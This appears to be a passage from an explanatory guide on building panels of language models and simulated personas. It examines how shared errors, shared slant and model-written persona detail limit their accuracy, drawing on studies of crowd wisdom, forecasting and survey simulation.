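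Their measurements on 15 open models fit this pattern. They used simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, both models accepted false claims slightly more often when they came from different families. Choosing a second model because it has a different developer is therefore a poor substitute for checking its accuracy.

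Contradiction checks can find some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both label "Sixty-one is smaller than seventty-two" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventty-two" as true, they share at least one mistake. But if both label only the false statement as true, their answers are consistent, and these checks can't distinguish them from two models that are right.

### When agreement is good evidence

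Agreement between models worked much better in mathematics. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solve a problem once without seeing the others' work, then took the most common answer. On 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American school competition, that answer was right 70% of the time, compared with 43% for the most common of 32 answers from Qwen3-235B alone.

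This happened even though the correlation between models from different families was 0.47, higher than in Kohli's panel. The formula counts the four models as only about 1.7 independent votes. This was possible because *r* measures whether models fail on the same problems, not which wrong answers they give. An open-ended mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers. If two models find the right one and the other two make different mistakes, the right answer wins with only half the votes.

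Suppose all four models get a problem wrong. If each has a 50% chance of giving the same tempting wrong answer, all four give it in 1 of 16 such cases. If the chance is 90%, all four give it about two thirds of the time. Liu calls the overall rate of unanimous wrong answers the shared-error floor, because voting can't reveal these errors.

| Test | Panel accuracy | Accuracy when unanimous | Unanimous and wrong, of all questions |
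|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 73% | – | 4.0% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 37% | 77% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 46% | 70% | 14.3% |

Agreement was less trustworthy in science, but the percentages are based on few unanimous answers. Judging from the GPQA figures, the panel was unanimous on only about 26 of 198 questions and right on 20 of them. Unanimous answers were still more accurate than the panel's answers overall, just 37% of which were right.

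The subject is also an imperfect guide, because unanimous mistakes were more common on OlympiadBench than on GPQA. The source of the mistake may matter more. Liu found that unanimous mistakes on GPQA came from shared conventions, such as giving an answer in the unit textbooks normally use. Slips in a long calculation are more likely to differ between models.

Most of the conflict between Liu and Kohli comes from differences in their tasks and comparisons. Kohli's models chose from two or three labels, and with two labels, any two models that are both wrong must agree. Kohli also compared the panel with its best member, while Liu mainly compared a panel with repeated answers from a single model. Liu accepts that voting does not beat the strongest member when the models differ greatly in ability.

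Voting can still improve accuracy when the effective number is low. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt checked labels for online shop products. With a correlation of 0.36, they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but together they were more accurate than any one of them.

When members disagree, their reasons can be more informative than the vote count. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, had a model compare members' reasoning where it diverged. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, this method recovered the right answer 65% of the time. The experiment used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters.

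### From shared errors to shared slant

A panel can be wrong about how many people hold each view on a question, such as whether a country should legalise assisted dying, even if the question has no established correct answer. If all the panel's members are wrong in the same direction, they share a slant.

Kohli's data contain a mild version of this. On the 51 MNLI items that all nine models got "wrong", an average of 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. The models chose a reading that a sizeable minority shared, but their votes did not show that most people disagreed.

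In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured shared slant directly. Sixteen models from six developers estimated how people had answered 961 survey questions. A model was worth 20 respondents if its average squared error matched that of a random sample of 20 people. If the models' errors were independent and their estimates were combined with the best possible weights, the panel would be worth the sum of the respondents each model was worth.

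| Questions | Best single model | Sum if errors were independent | All 16 combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 961 from older surveys | 23 | 207 | 25 |
| 250 from polls in October and November 2026 | 49 | 331 | 50 |

The typical gain from adding a second model to a stronger one was 2.7%, no better than the 1% to 3% from asking the same model twice. Memorised results cannot explain this small gain, because the recent polls took place after the models' training.

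Measured by squared distance, the two strongest models' estimates were almost three times closer to each other than to the real results. When the best model was off by more than five percentage points, the second-best was off in the same direction 93% of the time. Checking one leading model against another would therefore often give false reassurance.

Part of the slant also stays the same across populations. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) compared six older or smaller models, including GPT-4o and Mistral Large, with real answers to 60 questions in 12 countries. The six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors. Averaging their answers therefore left 58% of the typical model's squared error, whereas six equally accurate models with independent errors would have left about 17%. By this measure, the six were worth about 1.7 independent models (1/0.58).

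About two thirds of the shared error was constant across countries. If the models overstate support for an option by 15 points in both France and Japan, the estimated difference between the countries is still correct. Zerhoudi estimated these constant errors from seven countries and subtracted them from the estimates for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 points, but the disagreement between models did not change, so it could not have revealed the error that the correction removed.

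### From shared errors to shared omissions

A panel can also go wrong by leaving out a view that people hold. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, looked for such gaps in 21 models' answers to everyday requests, such as requests for travel tips or writing help. They also asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between responses that reflected different values. Some were traditional and others secular, while some emphasised economic and physical security and others personal autonomy.

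People's choices varied widely within every country. The models' English answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and autonomy and matched the preferences of only 41% of people. Sets of four separate answers from the same model included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and an answer that emphasised security 30% of the time.

Asking one model to write a set of four answers "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. A similar request had little effect in Yao's experiment, where each member answered separately. The results may differ because a model writing all four answers together can make each one unlike those before it.

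Suppose each member has a 10% chance of voicing a certain view. If members voice it independently, a panel of 20 misses the view 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Suppose instead that every member would voice it on 10% of questions and none would on the other 90%. Each member's chance is still 10%, but the panel misses the view 90% of the time, and adding members doesn't change that.

### Which steps of the mathematics carry over

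The ensemble decomposition applies unchanged to estimates of public opinion, where the right answer is the real share of people who hold a view. It does not apply to a persona's own opinion, because a simulated farmer and a simulated nurse may correctly disagree, as real farmers and nurses do. The error in the simulated farmer's answer is the gap between it and the answers of real farmers.

The effective number also applies to estimated shares, but the correlation must be calculated differently. The usual correlation subtracts each member's average error, which removes any slant that every member has on every question. Ten models could each overstate religious belief by 15 points, differ randomly otherwise, and appear fully independent. Bang and colleagues avoid this by calculating the correlation without subtracting the averages.

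The Condorcet theorem does not apply to the values themselves, because it assumes that one option is correct. A majority of personas in favour of a policy is no evidence that the policy is right. If the question is what most people think, a larger panel can be more likely to give the wrong answer. Suppose 45% of people hold a view, but each persona a model simulates has an independent 60% chance of expressing it. A panel of nine then wrongly shows a majority for the view 73% of the time, and a panel of 101 does so 98% of the time.

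Liu's reason for trusting the most common answer also fails for a panel on values. Voting helps in mathematics because the scattered answers it discards are mistakes, but on a values panel they may be the minority views that the builder wanted to find.

The effective number does not predict value coverage either, because a view is covered if even one answer expresses it. When answers are negatively correlated, four of them can have an effective number of ten (*r* = −0.2), meaning that their average is as stable as that of ten independent answers. But four answers can still express only a limited number of views. Coverage of whole people is a separate matter. Kumagae and Kaneko varied the temperature, level of reasoning and panel size, and no model matched real respondents as well as a simple statistical generator that preserved the links between people's answers.

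Agreement among panel members is still some evidence that a view is common, but its strength depends on how independent the members are. Suppose the view is equally likely to be common or rare, and that each member voices it with 70% probability if it is common and 30% if it is rare. If nine independent members all voice it, the odds that it is common rise to about 2,000 to 1, but if the nine are copies of one another, the odds are only 7 to 3. Agreement is not evidence in either case that the list of views is complete.

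### Calculating the number for a panel on values

A builder who uses several models to estimate opinion can calculate their effective number from past surveys:

1. Choose survey questions on the panel's subject, preferably from after the models' training. In Kohli's tests, the estimate settled after 200 to 300 items.
2. Have each model estimate the share of people who chose each option, either directly or from its own set of personas.
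3. Average the squared errors of the individual models over all the questions.
4. Average the models' estimates for each question, then calculate the average squared error of these combined estimates.
5. Divide the result of step 3 by the result of step 4.

Five equally accurate models with independent errors and no shared slant would score about 5, and five with identical errors would score 1. The score applies only to those models and that subject, so changing either requires a new calculation. If the panel is meant to compare two groups, the builder should instead use errors in the difference between the groups, since part of the slant may cancel.

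## Deciding whether to average the panel's answers

In 1906, visitors to an English livestock fair paid to guess how much an ox would weigh after slaughter. The scientist Francis Galton collected 800 of their tickets. The average guess was 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198, according to *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018).

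Averaging simulated answers could bring the same benefit if the panel behaves like a crowd, but not if it behaves like one person entering 800 guesses.

### One person guessing more than once

Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, tested whether averaging two guesses from the same person improves accuracy. They asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked without warning for a second guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Guessing again immediately gave about a tenth of the benefit of asking another person, and guessing again after three weeks gave about a third.

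Van Dolder and van den Assem measured the limit of this method with far more data. At the end of 2013, 2014 and 2015, a Dutch casino chain invited visitors to guess how many small objects were in a large transparent container. The people with the closest guesses shared €100,000. Visitors made 1.2 million guesses across the three contests, and about 60,000 people each year guessed more than once.

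Averaging five guesses from one person was as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.4 to 1.7 different people. Averaging ten guesses matched 1.6 to 2.0 people and, by extrapolation, averaging an unlimited number would match only 1.6 to 2.1.

A simple model of error explains the limit. Each guess is wrong by the sum of three parts: a bias μ that everyone shares, a personal bias with variance τ², and random noise with variance σ². Averaging endless guesses from one person removes only the noise, which leaves an expected squared error of μ² + τ². Averaging one guess from each of *T* people leaves μ² + (τ² + σ²)/*T*. The two are equal when

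*T* = 1 + σ²/τ²

After adjusting for people's guesses improving with practice, van Dolder and van den Assem found that personal bias varied about twice as much as noise. Averaging endless guesses from one person would therefore be about as accurate as averaging one guess each from 1.5 people.

Averaging a person's repeated guesses reduced error more when the guesses were further apart in time. Two guesses entered together had a correlation above 0.8, and averaging them reduced the squared error by 16% to 18%. When several weeks separated the guesses, the correlation fell to about 0.5, and with more than five weeks between them, averaging reduced the squared error by about 30%. People chose when to guess again, so something other than the delay may have contributed.

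Averaging does not remove the shared bias μ, however large the crowd. The 2015 contest drew 407,622 guesses, and their geometric mean was still 86% too high. The ordinary mean was 911% too high because a few people guessed enormous numbers. The geometric mean limits the influence of such numbers by averaging the logarithms of the guesses. For guesses of 10, 100 and 1,000, the ordinary mean is 370 and the geometric mean is 100. The geometric mean is usually the better choice when panel members disagree about the order of magnitude.

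### Are personas one person or many?

Waiting between runs doesn't help a language model, since each run starts without memory of the last. The closest equivalent is to change the persona. Whether this makes the model more like a crowd depends on how much of its error all its personas share.

Suppose a model's answers contain three independent errors: a bias of the model itself with variance 4, a bias that differs between personas with variance 1, and random noise with variance 1. A single answer then has an error variance of 6. Averaging endless answers from one persona reduces this to 5, and averaging answers from endless personas reduces it to 4. Averaging one answer from each of just two models with independent biases would reduce it to 3.

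Existing evidence suggests that the model's own bias is large. In survey simulations by Lee and colleagues, averaging the answers of 30 invented personas came no closer to the real survey results than using a one-line description. Bang and colleagues' test showed that different models' answers are not fully independent either.

Experiments with people give some reason to expect more from well-chosen personas. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, proposed improving a person's judgement by averaging estimates they reach in different ways. *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates* describes a version close to a persona panel. In five experiments, 6,425 adults made one estimate as themselves and another from the perspective of someone they often disagree with. The average of these two estimates was more accurate than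 the average of two ordinary guesses. Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'* reports that taking the perspective of a friend they usually agree with was no better than guessing again.

Whether averaging helps depends on how hard the question is. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* reports that a reanalysis of the data found no improvement, but three further experiments with 2,884 people showed that a disagreeing perspective helped on difficult questions and did harm on easier ones. Suppose the right answer is 50. Someone who first guesses 30 and then, from another perspective, 60 gets an average of 45, which is closer than either guess. Someone who knows enough to guess 49 first and then adds a 60 gets 54.5, which is further off than the first guess.

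A builder could settle the matter for a particular model with questions that have numerical answers from after its training:

1. Collect 20 answers to each question without a persona, 20 from different personas, one from each of several other models, and 20 from people.
2. For each source, calculate the squared error of the average as the number of answers grows.
3. Compare the levels at which the lines flatten.

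If the line for personas flattens at the same level as the line for repeated answers, averaging personas is no better than averaging one person's repeated guesses. If it falls well below that level and approaches the human line, the personas are closer to a crowd of different people. The builder should also compare the errors of single answers, because a model may estimate less accurately when it answers as someone who knows little about the subject, and that loss can cancel the gain from variety.

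### When people see one another's estimates

A crowd of real people can also lose its variety. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities recorded in 2006. The students gave five estimates for each question. They learned nothing about the others' estimates for two of the questions, saw the group's average after each round for another two, and saw every member's estimates for the last two. They earned money for accurate estimates in every round, but nothing extra for copying others.

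Estimates moved closer together when students saw the others' answers, but the group's average became no more accurate overall. It improved slightly when students saw only the average. Lorenz and colleagues attribute that improvement to the particular questions used, on which most students had guessed too low and a few very high guesses pulled the displayed average upwards.

Krogh and Vedelsby's identity states that the error of an average equals the members' average error minus their spread. Since the spread fell and the group's error stayed the same, the students' average error must have fallen by the same amount as the spread. A builder who checked only the individual answers would see this improvement and think the exchange had worked, even though the group's answer was no more accurate.

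The narrower range was also misleading because the true answer more often lay near its edge or outside it, yet the students became more confident. Someone consulting the group would have seen 12 confident people in close agreement, but would have had less reason to trust them than at the start.

The result does not hold for every crowd. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites earlier work in which people who received statistics or arguments from their group became more accurate. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that the effect of social influence depends on how the first estimates are distributed and on how much influence is concentrated in a few members. For example, moving towards the average can help if most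 people start too low and a few start far too high.

The safest approach for a builder who plans to average the answers is to collect them all before any panel member sees another's. Copies of a model that read each other's answers tend to converge even more than the students did.

### Diverse groups and groups of the best

Some people defend large, varied panels with the stronger claim that variety can matter more than skill. This claim comes from *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, where Hong and Page (2004) found that a randomly chosen team can beat a team of the individually best members.

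Their main evidence is a computer simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. The problem is a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height from 1 to 100, and higher points represent better answers. Each problem solver has three different numbers from 1 to 12. A solver with 4, 12 and 5 checks the point four places ahead and moves there if it is higher. It then does the same with 12 and 5, and keeps cycling through its numbers until none of the three leads to a higher point. In a team, each solver starts where the previous one stopped, and the team finishes when no member can climb further.

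Over 1,000 rings, teams of nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.8, compared with 92.5 for teams of the nine best, and won 97.6% of the time. The best solvers tended to be alike. On one ring, all nine had both 4 and 12 among their numbers, so they often got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem, which assumes that no solver always finds the highest point, that from any lower point at least one solver can find a higher one, and that one solver is better on average than all the others. It also treats identical copies of a solver as no better than one.

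Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argues that the theorem does little more than restate these assumptions. Suppose there are six kinds of solver. A random draw of 50 will almost certainly include all six kinds, which together always find the highest point. If someone draws 10,000 and keeps the best 50, those will almost certainly all be copies of the best kind, which sometimes gets stuck. The theorem therefore compares a team containing every kind of solver with a team containing only one. Thompson concludes that the theorem has no bearing on whom a company should hire.

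This objection is weaker for language models, because a builder can run 50 copies of the best one. But the assumption that some member of the panel can always improve the answer is still demanding, because models that share a mistake will all stop at the same point.

Thompson also showed that the theorem as first stated was wrong because it lacked a condition for points of equal height. Grim and colleagues report that Page accepted a correction in 2015. They also report Kuehn's 2017 argument that the other criticisms barely weaken the way political theorists use the result.

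Thompson also objects to the simulation. She built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than a typical random team. She concluded that the simulation showed the value of randomness. Grim and colleagues reply that the measure was poor because it counts solvers with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although they can take exactly the same steps. When Grim and colleagues chose teams to include as many different numbers as possible, those teams clearly beat the random ones. Planning a panel's members as a set had a similar advantage in Paglieri and colleagues' experiments.

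Which team does better also depends on the problem. On a completely random ring, a solver's score doesn't predict its score on the next ring, so the "best" solvers are just lucky. Grim and colleagues made neighbouring points more alike, which allowed skill to carry over from one ring to another. Once the rings were smooth enough, the team of the best solvers won, though by a small margin (0.760 to 0.756 in one case). The random team did better again when solvers had a wider choice of numbers.

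*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) rejects Page's reply and offers a theorem in the same style in which ability beats diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes from its own replication that these models cannot reliably show when diversity beats ability.

Even if Hong and Page are right, their result does not support averaging. Their teams don't average answers but keep a new one only if it is better, and every member agrees on which answer is better. This is like collecting many proposed repairs for a faulty program and testing each one, which is unlike a dispute about values because there people disagree about which answer is better.

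### Crowds of language models

Averaging across models looked very promising in an early comparison. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues had 12 models forecast 31 yes-or-no questions from a live tournament. The answers did not yet exist, so no model could have memorised them. The study found no clear difference in accuracy between the models' median forecast and that of a crowd of 925 people, but 31 questions are too few to rule out a sizeable one.

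In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tested 15 models on 254 questions from Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. Five of the models were small open models, and the other ten included GPT-5.4, Gemini Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model estimated the probability that a statement was true, using only what it had learned in training.

Douven scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the statement was true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast for a statement that turns out to be false scores 0.81, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

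The main test used 94 questions whose answers became known after all the models had been trained. Douven compared ordinary averages with two methods that learned from 160 earlier questions how to combine the models. One, logistic regression, gives each model a weight, adds up the weighted forecasts and converts the total into a probability. The other, a small neural network, can learn more complicated combinations. The last column below gives the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen true statement as more likely than a randomly chosen false one.

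| Method | Brier score | True rated above false |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 63% |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 66% |
| Simple average | 0.313 | 50% |
| Median | 0.343 | – |
| Answering 50% every time | 0.250 | 50% |

The learned combinations beat every individual model and the simple averages. But the best method was only slightly better than always answering 50%, which amounts to giving no opinion, and the simple average of 15 models was worse. Douven does not make this comparison.

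Some of the improvement probably came from avoiding confident mistakes. Logistic regression was closer than the simple average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so it must have gained a lot on a few of them. Douven also found a formula that uses only two models' forecasts and scored 0.243. It cannot give a probability below 27% or above 73%, which protects it from large errors. Douven had used about half of the 94 questions to develop the formula, so the score may overstate its accuracy.

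Learned weights made the forecasts more cautious and also separated true statements from false ones better than the simple average did. Douven found that the weights tended to be larger for models whose errors differed from the others' (a correlation of 0.48) and had almost no relation to individual accuracy. With only 15 models, a correlation of this size could be due to chance. Nine models received negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

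The models' results on questions with answers in the training data were very different from their results on later questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of the questions settled before its training data ended and on 44% of those settled later. On the original set of 208 questions, the average of the five small models had a Brier score 36% higher, and therefore worse, than the average of the ten larger ones. On the 94 later questions, it was 9% higher. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Rankings based on 94 questions are unstable, but a builder who weighted models by their scores on old questions would partly be rewarding memory.

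People did much better than the models in this test. The simple average of the models scored 0.266 on the 208 questions, where lower is better. The Manifold price from August 2025, when the most recent model's training data ended, scored 0.132. Most of the other models had older data, so this comparison favours the market. But each model also did worse than the price at its own cutoff, with a score 1.6 to 2.6 times as high.

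Douven sees no conflict with the earlier tie, because the 925 forecasters gave separate estimates, much like the models, while traders on a market respond to news and to one another. The models in Douven's test also could not search the web. Douven cites work by Halawi and colleagues (2024) in which a system that could search was nearly as accurate as a human crowd. The shortfall therefore applies to models that forecast from memory, and the test does not show how well a team of forecasting bots with access to news would do.

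Weights can also help when the panel chooses between fixed answers. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) compared seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 555 multiple-choice questions. The panel's most common answer was right 88.6% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the best single model. Weighting each model's vote by its record on other questions raised the panel's accuracy to 96.2%.

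On 99.8% of the questions, at least one of the seven models gave the right answer. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, since each question had only four options, but the simple vote discarded many right answers given by a minority of the models. When a panel answers questions about values, there is no answer key for learning better weights.

### When an average is a position nobody holds

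Suppose a valley has a dam ten metres high. Five panel members want to keep it because it produces electricity. The other five want to remove it so that salmon can reach the upper river. If the builder records each member's preferred height, the answers are five tens and five zeros, and the average is five metres. Nobody on the panel wants a five-metre dam, which would produce less electricity and still block the salmon, so the average represents neither of the positions the panel covered.

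The average also hides how divided the panel is. Ten members who all wanted a five-metre dam would give the same average. Averaging helps in a guessing contest because the differences between answers are errors that cancel out, but here the differences are the disagreement that the builder set out to find.

Other ways of reducing the panel's answers to one have a similar problem. If an eleventh member wants to keep the dam, both the median and the majority vote give ten metres, and the result leaves out the view of the other five. A written summary can do the same less visibly by recommending "a balanced approach" that no member proposed.

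Averaging suits questions with one right answer, including questions about how common a view is:

| Question | What to do with the answers |
|---|---|
| How many salmon will pass the site in the year after the dam is removed? | Average them |
| What percentage of residents want to remove the dam? | Average them |
| What should happen to the dam? | List the different positions and the reasons for each |

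A builder can average answers to the second question without losing any positions. If three models estimate that 40%, 50% and 60% of residents want to remove the dam, the average is 50%, and the report can still describe both sides without adding a third position. The estimates may all be biased in the same direction, so the builder still needs to check the average against real residents.

A midpoint is sometimes a reasonable decision. For example, a council dividing a budget between two groups may choose to split the difference. It is up to the council to make and defend that compromise, and the panel's report should still show what each side wanted.

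## Checking whether a larger panel gives false confidence

A panel's result can differ from the real figure because of random noise or systematic error. Random noise depends on which personas and tokens happened to be sampled, and it shrinks as the panel grows. Systematic error would remain even in a panel of unlimited size. The usual margin of error measures only the noise, so a large panel looks more reliable than a small one even when it has a serious systematic error.

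### How a precise result can be wrong

Suppose 40% of people support a policy, but a model's personas support it 60% of the time. If a share *p* of *n* responses is in favour, the usual 95% confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For random samples of real people, intervals calculated this way contain the true figure about 95% of the time. For this panel, they do so less and less often as it grows:

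| Responses | Interval if 60% are in favour | How often such intervals contain the true 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% to 90% | 62% |
| 100 | 50% to 70% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 57% to 63% | almost never |

With ten responses, the interval includes the true value but is too wide to be useful. With 100, it no longer includes the true value. With 1,000, it is only six points wide, and someone who read it as a poll would conclude that a clear majority supports the policy.

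In the same example, even an unlimited panel is only as accurate as a random sample of six real people. A panel's average squared error is the square of its systematic error plus the variance from noise. Here the systematic error adds 0.2² = 0.04 at any panel size, and the noise adds 0.24/*n* (0.24 is 0.6 × 0.4). A random sample of *m* real people has only noise, with a variance of 0.24/*m*, which equals 0.04 when *m* = 6. If the personas supported the policy 45% of the time, the systematic error would be five points, and an unlimited panel would be as accurate as 0.24/0.05² = 96 people.

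| Simulated responses | Equivalent number of people, 20-point error | Equivalent number of people, 5-point error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 87 |
| Unlimited | 6 | 96 |

With the 20-point error, going from 100 responses to 1,000 adds the equivalent of about a third of a person. Reducing the error to five points helps far more than any number of extra responses.

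Bang and colleagues used the same conversion when they rated their best single model as equivalent to 23 respondents on older surveys. If 40% of people say yes to a question, a sample of 23 respondents has a typical error of about ten percentage points.

### Setting a limit from questions with known answers

A builder doesn't know the systematic error on a new question, but can estimate how large it tends to be on similar questions that people have already answered. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, which they revised in June 2026, turn this idea into a rule for choosing the number of simulated responses. For a yes-or-no question, it works as follows:

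1. Collect similar questions with real answers, and simulate many responses to each.
2. For each question, calculate an interval from the first simulated response, then from the first two, the first three and so on.
3. For each number of responses, find the share of questions on which the interval misses the real respondents' average.
4. Choose the largest number of responses at which this share is no more than half the target error rate, provided the same is true of every smaller number. For a 95% interval, the limit is 2.5%.
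5. Simulate that many responses to the new question and report the interval.

Step 4 halves the target because the real respondents are only a sample. Suppose a simulated interval lies entirely above the true figure. The real respondents' average is about equally likely to fall above or below the true figure. If it falls below, it is outside the interval and step 3 counts the miss, but if it falls above, it may land inside the interval and the miss goes uncounted. Step 3 therefore counts at least about half of the misses.

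Huang and colleagues also widen every interval, by a factor of √2 in their experiments. Without this step, even a small systematic error can keep the intervals' success rate below 95% at every panel size.

They prove that the final interval contains the true figure with a probability of at least

1 − *α* − √(2/*m*)

where *α* is the target error rate and *m* is the number of questions with known answers. This version assumes that real averages fall above and below the truth equally often. The last term is large unless *m* is. In the tests on opinion questions, *m* was 231, so a nominal 95% interval had a guarantee of only about 86%. Raising the guarantee to 90% would take 800 questions. In practice, the intervals missed about as often as intended or less, so the guarantee is cautious.

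The guarantee holds for any model, because a poor one gets a small number of responses and therefore a wide interval. But it assumes that the new question is drawn at random from the same pool as the known ones. A builder who calibrates a panel on old questions about taxes has no guarantee for a question about a drug that became legal last week. The success rate is also an average over questions, so the intervals could fail on every question about one minority and still meet the target overall. The calibration also leaves out anyone missing from the known answers.

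Huang and colleagues compare a language model to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess machine with a person hidden inside. In this analogy, the model contains a fixed number of real people and each response comes from one of them at random, so further responses eventually repeat the same people. The number of people is roughly the number of responses the rule selects, divided by the square of the widening factor (here, 2).

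They estimated this number for eight models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. On 385 questions from American opinion surveys, GPT-4o had the highest estimate, about 58 people. On 412 mathematics questions that school pupils had answered, the estimate for every model was about 20 people or fewer. One possible reason is that models that can solve a problem are poor at reproducing pupils' mistakes, though the experiment did not test this.

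The figure of 58 depends on how the intervals are calculated. Huang and colleagues used a cautious formula that remains valid for small samples. At the roughly 116 responses the rule selected for GPT-4o, it gives an interval covering more than a third of the opinion scale. Narrower intervals would miss more often, so the rule would select fewer responses. The figure can therefore be used to compare models under the same method, but it isn't comparable with Bang and colleagues' 23.

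A builder with only a few dozen known questions can still make a rougher check by running the panel on them with 20, 100 and 500 responses and calculating the average squared error each time. If the error is about the same at 100 and 500, the last 400 responses only narrow the interval.

### When added detail increases the error

So far, the systematic error has stayed the same as the panel grew. It can also increase if a language model writes the material that the builder adds. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested this with about a million personas at four levels of detail:

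- The simplest personas had only an age, sex, race and state, drawn from American census data.
- At the next level, a model added measurable facts such as income, education and occupation, choosing from fixed categories.
- The third level added subjective traits that the model wrote freely, such as political affiliation and leisure interests.
- At the most detailed level, the model wrote an unrestricted description of the person.

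The personas then voted in simulated presidential elections. In the main example, Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and answered as them. The simplest personas came closest to the real 2024 result. Each increase in model-written detail moved the vote to the left, until every state voted Democratic. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, although the model had probably seen those results in training.

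Each state had 1,000 personas, so the usual formula would give a margin of error of about three points. Every version of the map was precise by that standard, including the one in which the Democrats won every state.

The drift also appeared in questions unrelated to elections. With more model-written detail, personas more often chose an expensive environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, and the film *La La Land* over *Transformers*. These questions had no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the shift was an error.

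The persona descriptions may help explain the cause. They became more positive as the model wrote more, often using words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and showing few signs of hardship. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) describes a similar slant in simulated survey answers about people's motives. The model also wrote the personas' political affiliations, so if it invents too many Democrats, it will produce too many Democratic votes. Before asking any questions, a builder can count the personas' parties, incomes and religions and compare the totals with census or survey figures.

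Detail is less risky when the model does not invent it, as with the ages and occupations in DEEPPERSONA. Better prompting can also reduce the error. *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) simulated the 2020 election in 21 states with GPT-4o. With demographic details alone, the weighted average error was 22.8 percentage points, almost all of it in the Democrats' favour. Adding the parties' programmes and the candidates' backgrounds reduced it to 15.0. Having the model infer each persona's ideology before choosing a vote reduced it to 5.2. GPT-4o may have memorised the 2020 result, so Yu and colleagues also simulated the 2024 election.

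The direction of the error varied. When Yu and colleagues used the demographics of real respondents to a 2016 election survey, the simplest prompt gave the Republicans 63% of the two-party vote, compared with 48% among the respondents. Adding political background raised the Republican share to 66%, while the version that inferred ideology gave 47%. Li and colleagues found that one model, Yi-34B, leaned to the right. Models can also differ in how they use a rating scale. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), the Korean model EXAONE tended to agree with statements, while Gemini tended to give low ratings. A builder therefore has to measure the error for the model, prompt and subject in use, rather than subtract a standard "left-wing bias".

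### Groups that sound like outsiders' ideas of them

A panel can give the right overall result and still misrepresent particular groups. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, examined this with 3,200 participants and 16 demographic identities in the United States. Some participants answered open questions as members of a group, while others answered as they imagined a member of that group would. The researchers then checked which set of answers was closer to those of four models, including GPT-4, run in July and August 2023.

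They expected the models to resemble the outsiders because online text rarely identifies its author's race, gender or disability. When a text does mention such an identity, someone outside the group may well have written it.

For some groups, the models' answers were closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers. On a question about what it is like to belong to the group in America today, four models were compared on six measures of similarity, giving 24 comparisons per group. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 talked about being unable to see the crowds at the border.

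The pattern was weaker on political questions, where White personas came closer to the imitations in only 15 of 48 comparisons, and there was little difference on tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive. The risk is greatest when a question is about the experience of belonging to a group.

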